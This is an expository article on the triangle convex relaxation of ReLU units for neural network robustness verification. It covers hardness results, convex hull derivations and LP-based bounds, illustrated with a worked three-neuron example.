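# The triangle relaxation of a ReLU and the limit it sets on neural network verification

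## The certification problem and why it is relaxed

The triangle relaxation is used to prove that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in some region. It replaces the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a non-linear function used in many networks, with a triangular convex region. This turns the question about the network into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently, though the answer may be too pessimistic. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of fast verification methods cannot compute a better bound than this kind of relaxation allows.

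Such proofs are needed because a trained classifier that does very well on ordinary test images may change its answer when someone alters the pixels slightly. More testing cannot rule this out because the input space is effectively infinite and nobody can check it point by point, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Verification aims to prove a statement about the whole region at once.

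### From a network to a minimisation problem

A ReLU network alternates affine layers with ReLUs. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is then applied to each coordinate of the result. The input z of a ReLU is called its pre-activation, and the output y its post-activation. The neuron is on when z is positive, so that y = z, and off when z is negative, so that y = 0. A final affine layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

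Suppose the network classifies an input x₀ correctly. The ℓ∞ perturbation set of radius ε around x₀ contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. This set is a box with sides of length 2ε. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets all the pixels change at once, each independently by up to a tenth of the full range. Other norms give other shapes, but Liu and colleagues note that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are common choices because they lead to linear constraints.

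The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's. If the margin has a proven positive lower bound B over the whole box, no permitted perturbation can make the rival's score equal or exceed the correct class's. With ten classes, nine such bounds, one per rival, prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof applies only to this x₀ and this ε.

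The best possible B for one rival is the solution of a minimisation problem. Write L for the number of hidden layers, y⁽⁰⁾ for the input x, and W⁽ᵏ⁾ and b⁽ᵏ⁾ for the weights and biases of layer k. The problem is then:

- minimise a·y⁽ᴸ⁾ + a₀
- over all x in the box, subject to
- z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for every hidden layer k (the affine constraints)
- y⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾) for every hidden layer k (the ReLU constraints)

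The vector a is the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix, and a₀ is the difference between their biases, so the quantity to minimise is the margin. This objective, the box and the affine constraints are all linear, which leaves the ReLU constraints as the only nonlinear part of the problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that the problem would reduce to a linear program if every activation were the identity function.

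### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each free to range over [−1, 1], and one hidden layer of three neurons:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- z3 = x1 − 1/2
- margin = c − y1 − y2 + y3

The constant c is a bias with no fixed value. A larger c makes the network easier to certify, so we can measure a verification method by its required constant, the value c must exceed for the method to succeed. A tighter method has a smaller required constant, and no sound method can have a smaller one than exact verification.

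To find the exact answer, hold x1 fixed and let x2 vary. The sum y1 + y2 is then a bent line in x2 that bends only upwards, so its largest value lies at an end of the interval, where x2 is 1 or −1. At either end one of the two pre-activations equals x1 + 1, which is never negative, and the other equals x1 − 1, which is never positive. Hence y1 + y2 is at most x1 + 1. Since y3 does not depend on x2, the most that the network can subtract from c is the maximum over x1 of

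x1 + 1 − max(0, x1 − 1/2).

This grows to 3/2 as x1 rises to 1/2, then stays there because y3 grows as fast as x1 from that point on. The minimum margin is therefore c − 3/2, and the exact required constant is 3/2. The input (1, 1) attains this minimum, with y1 = 2, y2 = 0 and y3 = 1/2.

That argument leaned on the symmetry of the example. A method that works for any network can instead go through the on/off patterns of the ReLUs, since fixing a pattern makes everything linear:

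| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Margin on this piece | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | c − x1 − 1/2 | c − 3/2 |
| on | on | off | c − 2·x1 | c − 1 |
| on | off | on | c − x2 − 1/2 | c − 3/2 |
| on | off | off | c − x1 − x2 | c − 3/2 |
| off | on | on | c + x2 − 1/2 | c − 3/2 |
| off | on | off | c − x1 + x2 | c − 3/2 |
| off | off | off | c | c |

The eighth pattern, with only neuron 3 on, is empty because x1 is negative whenever z1 and z2 are both negative. The smallest entry in the last column is again c − 3/2.

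A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, so three ReLUs give at most eight. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that splitting every ReLU runs into this growth in practice. Their solver, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programs and splits a ReLU only when it has to. They used it to prove properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, where full enumeration could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that Reluplex can still take a few hours on a single data point for a network of that size.

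### Sound methods, complete methods and interval arithmetic

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" it returns is correct. Going through all the patterns is both sound and complete. Most fast methods are sound but not complete, because they minimise the margin over a larger set that includes combinations of neuron values no real input produces. The minimum over this larger set can't be higher than the true minimum, so if it is positive, the true minimum is positive too.

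A relaxed verifier therefore never certifies a vulnerable input, though it may fail to certify a robust one. A negative relaxed bound may reflect a real weakness or only the looseness of the relaxation, so it does not show that the network is vulnerable. Showing that requires an input that fools the network, which attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) search for.

Interval arithmetic is about the simplest sound method there is. It carries a proven lower bound l and upper bound u for each neuron from one layer to the next. Given intervals [lⱼ, uⱼ] for the values that enter an affine layer, a neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b gets the lower bound

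l = b + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over negative weights),

and its upper bound u comes from exchanging lⱼ and uⱼ. The ReLU then maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The cost is comparable to that of running the network a few times.

In the example, z1 and z2 both get the interval [−2, 2], and z3 gets [−3/2, 1/2]. Each interval has a negative lower end and a positive upper end, so any of the three neurons may be on or off as far as the bounds show. Such neurons are unstable. (A neuron whose interval lies on one side of zero is just a linear function and gives no trouble.) After the ReLUs, y1 and y2 lie in [0, 2] and y3 in [0, 1/2]. To bound the margin from below, interval arithmetic takes the largest y1, the largest y2 and the smallest y3:

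c − 2 − 2 + 0 = c − 4.

Interval arithmetic requires a constant c of 4, while the exact requirement is 3/2. With c = 2, for example, the network is robust with a worst-case margin of 1/2, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2 on that margin, so it cannot certify the network.

The difference of 5/2 arises because interval arithmetic cannot represent the fact that the neurons share their inputs. Each neuron can reach both ends of its interval, but not at the same input as the others. For y1 to equal 2, the input must be (1, 1), where y2 is 0. In fact, y1 + y2 never exceeds 2, which accounts for 2 of the 5/2. The remaining 1/2 comes from y3, because y1 + y2 reaches 2 only when x1 = 1, where y3 is 1/2, whereas the bound uses 0.

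### Why no fast method is always exact

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no verification algorithm can be both fast and exact. Katz and colleagues approached the problem from the attacker's side, asking whether, given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, some input satisfies them all. They argued that this problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose positive answers a computer can check in polynomial time. If any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, then all of them do, and P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

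The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (variables or negated variables). The problem is to decide whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes at least one literal in every clause equal to 1. For each clause with literals q1, q2 and q3, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 otherwise. The sum of these values equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always tell whether the sum can reach that number would therefore solve 3-SAT.

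Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the published proof. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force them towards 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a very small ε. But x = 1/2 also meets this condition, because it gives 0. Requiring ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) to equal 1/2 would work, since within [0, 1] only 0 and 1 satisfy it. Katz and colleagues also used the satisfying input as the evidence for a computer to check, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, because once the pattern is known, only a linear program remains.

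The theorem still holds after these repairs, and Sälzer and Lange strengthened it by showing that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. Their argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, so a relaxation has to act on them.

Certification is the opposite problem, deciding whether no bad input exists, and so belongs to coNP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it is coNP-hard for networks with two layers and a single output, over any input set that contains an open set. Oddly shaped input regions therefore do not explain the difficulty. For the ℓ∞ box, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a reduction from 3-SAT in which the maximum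 of a network N over the unit cube is n if the formula is satisfiable and at most n − 1 if it is not.

In this last construction, let the margin be n − 1/2 − N(x). Its minimum is −1/2 for a satisfiable formula and at least 1/2 for an unsatisfiable one. If a polynomial-time method produced a sound lower bound that was positive whenever the true minimum was, the sign of the bound would decide 3-SAT. So unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time bound is loose enough to be zero or negative on some network whose true minimum margin is at least 1/2. This applies to the triangle relaxation and to any polynomial-time method that might replace it.

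The robustness radius is the largest perturbation size that leaves the answer unchanged. If the true radius is r₀ and a verifier certifies r, the approximation ratio is r₀/r. Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating the radius is hard: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as n grows. For a sense of scale, ln n is about 9.2 when n = 10,000, though the theorem concerns growth with n and not any particular network.

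The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. In the simplest version, each input switches one set on or off, each hidden neuron indicates whether its element is covered, and the output is positive only if every element is covered. Starting from the all-zero input, the smallest successful attack has the same size as the smallest cover, where the size of an attack is its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Approximating the size of the smallest cover is known to be hard, so approximating the size of the smallest attack is hard too.

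This theorem is about the radius in the ℓ1 norm, so it does not cover the ℓ∞ norm or the margin. More recent results partly address the margin. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that it is hard to approximate a ReLU network's maximum over a polyhedron within any multiplicative factor, because it is already hard to tell whether the maximum is positive. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether the output stays at or above 1/2 is coNP-complete even for networks with a single input in [0, 1] and layers only four neurons wide. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that when a network of that width is applied repeatedly, even approximating the worst output within a small additive error is NP-hard.

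These are all worst-case results. They do not show that the networks people train are among the bad cases, or that two different methods are loose on the same networks, so how loose a given bound is on a given trained network has to be measured. Katz and colleagues expected Reluplex to perform poorly in the worst case, but found that it could still ignore many of the ReLUs during a search.

### What a convex relaxation changes

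A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. A linear program minimises a linear function subject to finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

The graph of an unstable ReLU is not convex. Over the interval [−2, 2] of the example's first neuron, it contains the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), but not their midpoint (0, 1), because ReLU(0) is 0. A convex relaxation must include such midpoints, and therefore some neuron values that never occur. How many others it includes depends on the relaxation. Interval arithmetic allows y1 to take any value in [0, 2] regardless of z1, which gives a rectangle around the graph, and it also discards the affine relations between neurons. A tighter relaxation keeps those relations exactly, since they are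 already linear, and replaces the rectangle with the convex hull of the graph, a triangle with a quarter of the rectangle's area.

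## Drawing the tightest convex set around one ReLU

Whether a ReLU needs a relaxation at all depends on where its interval [l, u] lies relative to zero. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), which presents a recent verification tool, distinguishes three cases:

- Always off: u ≤ 0, so y = 0 for every permitted input.
- Always on: l ≥ 0, so y = z for every permitted input.
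- Unstable: l < 0 < u.

If the neuron is always off or always on, its graph over [l, u] is one straight segment. A segment is its own convex hull, so a verifier can replace the ReLU exactly with y = 0 or y = z. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) therefore relaxes only the unstable neurons. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives an example of a neuron that needs no relaxation. Its input is z = −2x − 1/5 with x in [0, 1], so z never exceeds −1/5 and the neuron always outputs 0.

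### The three inequalities

The graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Any convex set that contains the graph must contain these three points and therefore all their weighted averages, which fill the triangle with those points as corners. The triangle is convex, and it contains the graph because the two segments are two of its sides. The triangle is therefore the graph's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

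Each side of the triangle gives one inequality:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities come from the sides of the triangle that lie on the ReLU's graph. The third comes from the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l).

To prove that these inequalities describe the triangle and nothing more, take any point (z, y) and try to write it as a weighted average of the corners. Call the weights p for (l, 0), q for (0, 0) and r for (u, u), with p + q + r = 1. Only the last corner has a non-zero second coordinate, so y = ru. The first coordinate is z = pl + ru = pl + y. Solving for the weights gives

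- r = y/u
- p = (y − z)/|l|
- q = 1 − y/u − (y − z)/|l|

The point lies in the triangle exactly when all three weights are at least 0. The condition r ≥ 0 is equivalent to y ≥ 0, and p ≥ 0 is equivalent to y ≥ z. Multiplying q ≥ 0 by |l|u and collecting the terms in y gives y(u − l) ≤ u(z − l), which is the third inequality. Together, the three inequalities imply l ≤ z ≤ u, so a verifier does not have to impose these bounds separately on an unstable neuron.

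On the interval [−2, 2], for example, the point (0, 1) has weights p = 1/2, q = 0 and r = 1/2, so it is in the triangle.

### How much the triangle adds to the graph

The triangle has a horizontal side of length |l| and a height of u, so its area is |l|u/2. For someone judging a bound, the vertical error is more informative. It is the amount by which the upper line exceeds the true output at a given z:

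- for z ≤ 0 it is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows as z rises;
- for z ≥ 0 it is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z rises.

The largest error is therefore at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). A relaxed output can be higher than the true one but never lower, because the two lower sides of the triangle coincide with the graph of the ReLU.

The example network has two different intervals, since neurons 1 and 2 share [−2, 2] while neuron 3 has [−3/2, 1/2]:

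| Quantity | Formula | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper line | u(z − l)/(u − l) | z/2 + 1 | z/4 + 3/8 |
| Area of the triangle | −lu/2 | 2 | 3/8 |
| Largest vertical error | −lu/(u − l) | 1 | 3/8 |
| Area of the interval-arithmetic rectangle | u(u − l) | 8 | 1 |

The area is always half the interval's width times the largest error. Neuron 3's area and largest error are equal because its interval has width 2.

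The error depends on where zero falls in the interval as well as on the interval's width. The error, −lu/(u − l), equals 1/(1/|l| + 1/u), which is always less than the smaller of |l| and u and at least half of it. An interval of [−0.01, 5] gives an error of about 0.01, while [−5, 5] gives 2.5. Both neurons are unstable, but the second has about 250 times the error, so the number of unstable neurons is only a rough guide to how loose a relaxation will be.

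Scaling both ends of the interval by the same factor scales the largest error by that factor and the triangle's area by its square. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy network in which one neuron also computes x1 + x2, but both inputs range over [−2, 2]. That neuron's interval is [−4, 4], so its largest error is 2 and its triangle's area is 8, compared with 1 and 2 for the first neuron here.

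### Where the relaxation comes from

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced these three inequalities for a verifier called Planet. Planet is an exact verifier that, like Reluplex, searches through on/off choices for the neurons. Ehlers added a linear approximation of the whole network so that the search could rule out many choices early. Bunel and colleagues describe Planet's constraints as the convex hull of each nonlinearity taken separately. Fast incomplete verifiers later used this relaxation without the search.

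The same triangle also comes out of mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables of a linear program may take only whole-number values. One standard encoding gives each unstable ReLU a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, and imposes

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 0, the constraints force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. With δ = 1, they force y = z and z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. The encoding is exact, but requiring δ to be 0 or 1 makes the resulting problem hard to solve. The usual relaxation lets δ take any value between 0 and 1.

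Gokavarapu proves that eliminating δ from this relaxed encoding gives exactly the triangle. A short argument is to fix z and find the largest possible y. As δ increases, the limit uδ on y rises and the limit z − l(1 − δ) falls, so y can be largest when the two are equal. This happens at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), where both limits are u(z − l)/(u − l), the height of the triangle's upper side. The same δ permits every smaller y down to ReLU(z).

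This result depends on using the proven l and u as the constants in the encoding. Using −10 and 10 for the first neuron of the example is valid but careless, because the relaxed encoding then gives the triangle over [−10, 10]. That triangle permits y = 5 at z = 0, while the triangle over [−2, 2] permits at most 1.

### The general rule for other activation functions

Proposition B.1 of Salman and colleagues describes the closed convex hull of the graph of any activation function σ that is bounded over the interval [l, u]. The triangle is the case where σ is the ReLU. The hull is the set of points (z, y) with z in [l, u] and y between the lower and upper envelopes of σ, and it is closed in the sense that it includes its boundary. The lower envelope is the greatest closed convex function that never exceeds σ, and the upper envelope is the least closed concave function that never falls below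 it. A function is concave if its negative is convex.

The proof uses the fact that a closed convex hull is the intersection of all closed half-planes that contain the set. If a half-plane containing the graph consists of the points on or above a line, that line lies on or below σ throughout the interval, and all such lines together define the lower envelope. Similarly, the half-planes below a line have boundaries on or above σ, and these define the upper envelope. The remaining half-planes have vertical boundaries and restrict z to [l, u].

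The ReLU is convex, so it is its own lower envelope, which gives y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Any concave function that lies on or above the ReLU is at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so between l and u it lies on or above the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). The chord is concave and never falls below the ReLU, so it is the upper envelope.

That argument uses only convexity, so it also applies to the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) when u ≤ 0, since the sigmoid is convex for negative z. *The Luna Bound Propagator* uses the chord as the upper bound in that case. Over an interval that crosses zero, the sigmoid changes from convex to concave, and its hull has a partly curved boundary. Salman and colleagues show the same for the similarly shaped function tanh, whose hull is bounded by two straight segments and parts of the curve. A linear program with finitely many inequalities can only approximate such a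 hull, while three inequalities describe the hull of a ReLU exactly.

We can also use the rule to check whether a proposed relaxation is as tight as possible. Ehlers gave linear constraints for max pooling, an operation that outputs the largest of several inputs, and Salman and colleagues point out that they are not optimal. For two inputs a and b, each in [0, 1], Ehlers's upper constraint on the output y is y ≤ a + b, which permits y = 2 when a = b = 1. The upper envelope of max(a, b) is the smaller of a + b and 1, so the convex hull permits only y = 1 at that point.

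The upper envelope also determines which single straight lines are worth considering as upper bounds. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) proves that a line steeper than the envelope's greatest slope is never a good choice, because a line with exactly that slope gives a tighter bound everywhere except possibly at the left end of the interval. A matching result rules out lines with less than the envelope's smallest slope. The upper envelope of an unstable ReLU has only one slope, u/(u − l), so there is one best upper line. Faster methods differ in which lower line they keep, because no single line can match both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z.

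### What "tightest" covers

If all we know about a neuron's pre-activation z is that it lies in [l, u], the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of that neuron using only z and its post-activation y. Salman and colleagues use "optimal" to mean the best convex relaxation of one nonlinear constraint. They do not claim that combining these relaxations gives the convex hull of everything the network can do. They state that for networks with several hidden layers, the true hull is strictly smaller than the combined relaxations, even if every interval is as narrow as possible.

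Using only z loosens the relaxation even for one neuron. The first neuron of the example has z1 = x1 + x2, which is 0 at the input (1, −1), so the triangle includes y1 = 1 there. But (1, −1) is a corner of the input box and is not an average of other permitted inputs. The convex hull of the neuron's graph in terms of x1, x2 and y1 therefore contains only the true value at that input, y1 = 0. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) derive such hulls for any number of inputs and show that they can be much tighter than the triangle.

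### A whole layer at once

Proposition B.3 of Salman and colleagues settles whether a verifier could do better by taking the convex hull of a whole layer instead of treating its neurons one at a time. It covers only the case where the only information about the layer is an interval for each pre-activation. The pre-activations then range over a box, meaning each can take any value in its interval whatever the others do. The proposition applies to what they call non-interactive layers, in which no two outputs depend on the same pre-activation. A ReLU layer is non-interactive because each yⱼ depends only on zⱼ.

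For such a layer, the convex hull is the product of the individual hulls, so a point belongs to it exactly when each pair (zⱼ, yⱼ) lies in its own triangle. The product of the triangles contains the hull because it is convex and contains the layer's graph. To show that the hull also contains the product, suppose there are two neurons, with a point P in the first triangle and a point Q in the second. P is an average of the first triangle's corners Aᵢ with weights λᵢ, and Q is an average of the second triangle's corners Bⱼ with weights μⱼ. Then (P, Q) is the average of all the pairs (Aᵢ, Bⱼ) with weights λᵢμⱼ, which are non-negative and sum to 1. Every pair of corners lies on the layer's graph, because the box permits every combination of pre-activations, so (P, Q) lies in the hull. Repeating the step extends the result to any number of neurons.

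Once the pre-activation intervals are fixed, relaxing several neurons together gives a tighter convex relaxation than relaxing each one separately only if it also uses some relation between the pre-activations, or between them and their inputs.

The example network has such relations. Since x1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and x2 = (z1 − z2)/2, and both inputs lie in [−1, 1], the pairs (z1, z2) that really occur are those with |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. They form a diamond that fills only half of the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2] and misses all four of its corners. Because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, every real input satisfies

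y1 + y2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

This inequality is linear, so it also holds throughout the convex hull of the values that occur. Adding the upper lines of the two triangles gives y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2, which is weaker by 1. At the input (0, 0), the triangles allow y1 = y2 = 1, which sum to 2, while the hull allows a sum of at most 1.

Keeping the affine equations exact does not remove this false point, because z1 = z2 = 0 is a possible pair of pre-activations. The relaxation is loose because it draws each triangle as if the other neuron's pre-activation could take any value in its interval. Several methods avoid this by relaxing neurons jointly. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026), for example, describes exact hulls for pairs of neurons that share an input.

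### Narrower intervals give smaller triangles

A verifier can also shrink a triangle by proving a narrower interval for the neuron's input. If [l′, u′] lies inside [l, u], the graph of the ReLU over [l′, u′] is part of its graph over [l, u], so the triangle over [l, u] contains it. The convex hull of the smaller graph is the smallest convex set that contains that graph, so it lies inside the original triangle. This holds even if the narrower interval makes the neuron stable, in which case the hull is a segment.

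Suppose a better method raised the lower bound of the first neuron's interval from −2 to −1. (No method can do this in the example, because −2 is exact.) The upper line would change from z/2 + 1 to 2(z + 1)/3, the largest error would fall from 1 to 2/3, and the triangle's area would halve. Raising the lower bound to 0 would remove the error.

When the input range shrinks, the upper line has to be redrawn to get the full benefit. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, a neuron has z = x − 3/4 with x in [0, 1], so z lies in [−3/4, 1/4] and the upper line simplifies to y ≤ x/4. Gokavarapu then restricts x to [0, 1/2] and uses the same line to conclude that y ≤ 1/8. This bound is correct but loose, because z now lies in [−3/4, −1/4], so the neuron is always off and y = 0.

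Narrowing the interval is safe only if the new bounds are proven. If a verifier wrongly used [−1, 1] for the first neuron, its triangle would exclude the point (2, 2), which the network reaches at the input (1, 1). A certificate based on that triangle could then be false.

If every interval stays the same or narrows, each new triangle lies within the old one, and so the new set over which the verifier minimises the margin lies within the old set. The minimum over a subset cannot be lower, so tighter intervals never weaken the bound. Methods that keep a single lower line lack this guarantee if they choose its slope afresh for each interval, because the new line may allow points that the old one excluded.

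Ehlers's procedure benefits from this property. It computes the first intervals with interval arithmetic, draws the triangles, and then solves linear programs over the relaxed network to find the smallest and largest values each neuron can take. These values become the endpoints of the new intervals, and the procedure can repeat the step with the smaller triangles. Since each triangle implies l ≤ z ≤ u, the new intervals lie inside the old ones.

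## Building the linear program and solving it exactly

A verifier cannot draw a neuron's triangle until it knows the neuron's interval. Beyond the first hidden layer, a good interval in turn depends on the triangles of the neurons before it. The verifier therefore works from the input towards the output:

1. Compute the interval of every neuron in the first hidden layer. Each pre-activation there is an affine function of inputs that range independently over the box, so interval arithmetic already gives the exact endpoints.
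2. Replace each unstable neuron in that layer with its triangle, and each stable one with y = 0 or y = z.
3. For each neuron in the next layer, solve two LPs over all the constraints collected so far. One minimises the neuron's pre-activation, which gives l, and the other maximises it, which gives u.
4. Relax that layer as in step 2, and repeat step 3 until the last hidden layer has its triangles.
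5. For each rival class, minimise the margin over all the constraints. The verifier certifies the network on this box if every minimum is positive.

This is sound because no step excludes neuron values that the network can produce. If the constraints for the first k layers admit every achievable combination of neuron values, the two LPs for a neuron in layer k + 1 optimize over a set that includes all its achievable pre-activations. Its bounds l and u are therefore valid, and its triangle contains every achievable pair (z, y).

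The layers have to be handled in this order, but the LPs within a layer can be solved in any order, as *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) points out. Salman and colleagues used this to solve each layer's LPs in parallel on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

### How large the problem is

For a network with d inputs and N hidden neurons, the LP in step 5 has d + 2N variables, because each neuron has a z and a y. Its constraints are 2d bounds on the inputs, N affine equations, three inequalities for each unstable neuron and one equation for each stable neuron. The LP for the example network has 8 variables and 4 + 3 + 9 = 16 constraints.

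Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call this a small LP, since the number of variables and constraints grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. But the affine equations contain one coefficient for every weight, so wide fully connected layers make the LP larger than these counts suggest.

The number of LPs is the larger problem. Step 3 requires two for every neuron after the first hidden layer, and step 5 requires one for each rival class. One of the networks that Salman and colleagues tested has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and classifies MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. Its final LP has 784 + 400 = 1,184 variables, and certifying one image takes 200 + 9 = 209 LPs. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) counts two LPs for every neuron in the network and warns that the computation scales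 badly to large and deep networks.

Salman and colleagues estimated that if each LP took 10 seconds, verifying ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons would take about a million seconds on one CPU node, or roughly 11 days. Their estimate counts one LP per neuron, so solving separate LPs for l and u could double the time. LPs also take longer to solve for neurons nearer the output, since each LP contains all the layers before its neuron.

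If interval arithmetic already proves that a neuron is stable (always on or always off), the verifier can skip both of its LPs, because the ReLU can be replaced exactly by the identity or by zero, without using the endpoints. Salman and colleagues did not skip these LPs. They suggest this may be why their LPs took longer on robustly trained networks than on normally trained ones, whereas MILP solvers are faster on the robustly trained ones.

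### LP-ALL and LP-LAST

Salman and colleagues call the full procedure LP-ALL. They compare it with LP-LAST, which needs less computation because it skips the LPs in step 3 and takes the intermediate intervals from a fast method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. LP-LAST solves only the LPs in step 5, which for a network with ten classes is nine per image, regardless of the number of neurons.

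LP-ALL and LP-LAST both solve their final LP exactly, but the LPs differ because the two algorithms draw the triangles over different intervals. "The optimum of the triangle LP" is therefore ambiguous unless the intervals are specified. LP-ALL's intervals lie inside those of LP-LAST, so its triangles do too, and its bound is never lower. Someone who reads that a verifier "solves the LP relaxation" should check how its intermediate intervals were computed.

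Solving an exact MILP for each interval would give tighter intervals. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* uses LPs instead, because the effort of solving the MILPs quickly exceeds what the tighter intervals save later. The same tradeoff arises when an exact verifier uses the intervals. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, study how the tightness of the intervals affects the effort of solving the resulting MILP.

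### Solving the example

The example network has one hidden layer, so LP-ALL and LP-LAST coincide. The LP minimises c − y1 − y2 + y3 over the box, subject to the three affine equations and the three triangles drawn earlier. The margin falls as y1 and y2 rise, so their upper lines limit how low it can go. It rises with y3, so the lower sides of the third triangle matter there. Combining y1 ≤ z1/2 + 1, y2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 and y3 ≥ z3 gives

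c − y1 − y2 + y3 ≥ c − (z1 + z2)/2 − 2 + z3.

Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z3 = x1 − 1/2, the right-hand side is c − x1 − 2 + x1 − 1/2 = c − 5/2, so no feasible point has a smaller margin. The LP reaches this value at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where z1 = z2 = 1 and z3 = 1/2. The triangles allow y1 = y2 = 3/2 and y3 = 1/2 there, which gives a margin of c − 3 + 1/2 = c − 5/2.

The required constant of the triangle LP is therefore 5/2, compared with 3/2 for exact verification and 4 for interval arithmetic. If c = 3, the LP certifies the network with a bound of 1/2, while interval arithmetic gives a bound of −1. If c = 2, the network is still robust, but neither method can certify it.

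At the input (1, 0), the real network has y1 = y2 = 1, so the LP overstates each of these outputs by 1/2. The LP uses the third neuron's true output at this input, so these two errors account for the whole difference of 1 between 5/2 and 3/2.

### How the looseness passes to the next layer

Now add a second hidden layer containing a single neuron, with

z4 = y1 + y2 − y3 − 2 and y4 = ReLU(z4).

The exact solution of the example showed that the true maximum of y1 + y2 − y3 is 3/2. The minimum is 0, reached for example at the input (0, 0). The true interval of z4 is therefore [−2, −1/2], so the neuron is always off and y4 = 0.

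A verifier that follows the procedure must solve two LPs to find this interval. The first maximises z4 and gives 5/2 − 2 = 1/2, by the calculation above.

The second LP minimises z4. For neurons 1 and 2, adding 7/8 of y ≥ 0 to 1/8 of y ≥ z gives y ≥ z/8, so y1 + y2 ≥ (z1 + z2)/8 = x1/4. The upper line of the third triangle gives y3 ≤ z3/4 + 3/8 = x1/4 + 1/4. Subtracting gives y1 + y2 − y3 ≥ −1/4, so z4 ≥ −9/4. The LP reaches this value at the input (0, 0), where the triangles allow y1 = y2 = 0 and y3 = 1/4.

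The LP interval is thus [−9/4, 1/2], so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable even though it is always off. Interval arithmetic gives the wider interval [−5/2, 2].

Suppose the final LP maximises y4. With the LP interval, the upper line of the new triangle is y4 ≤ (2/11)(z4 + 9/4). With the arithmetic interval, it is y4 ≤ (4/9)(z4 + 5/2). In both cases the constraints on the first layer keep z4 at or below 1/2, so the upper bound on y4 is 1/2 with the LP interval and 4/3 with the arithmetic interval.

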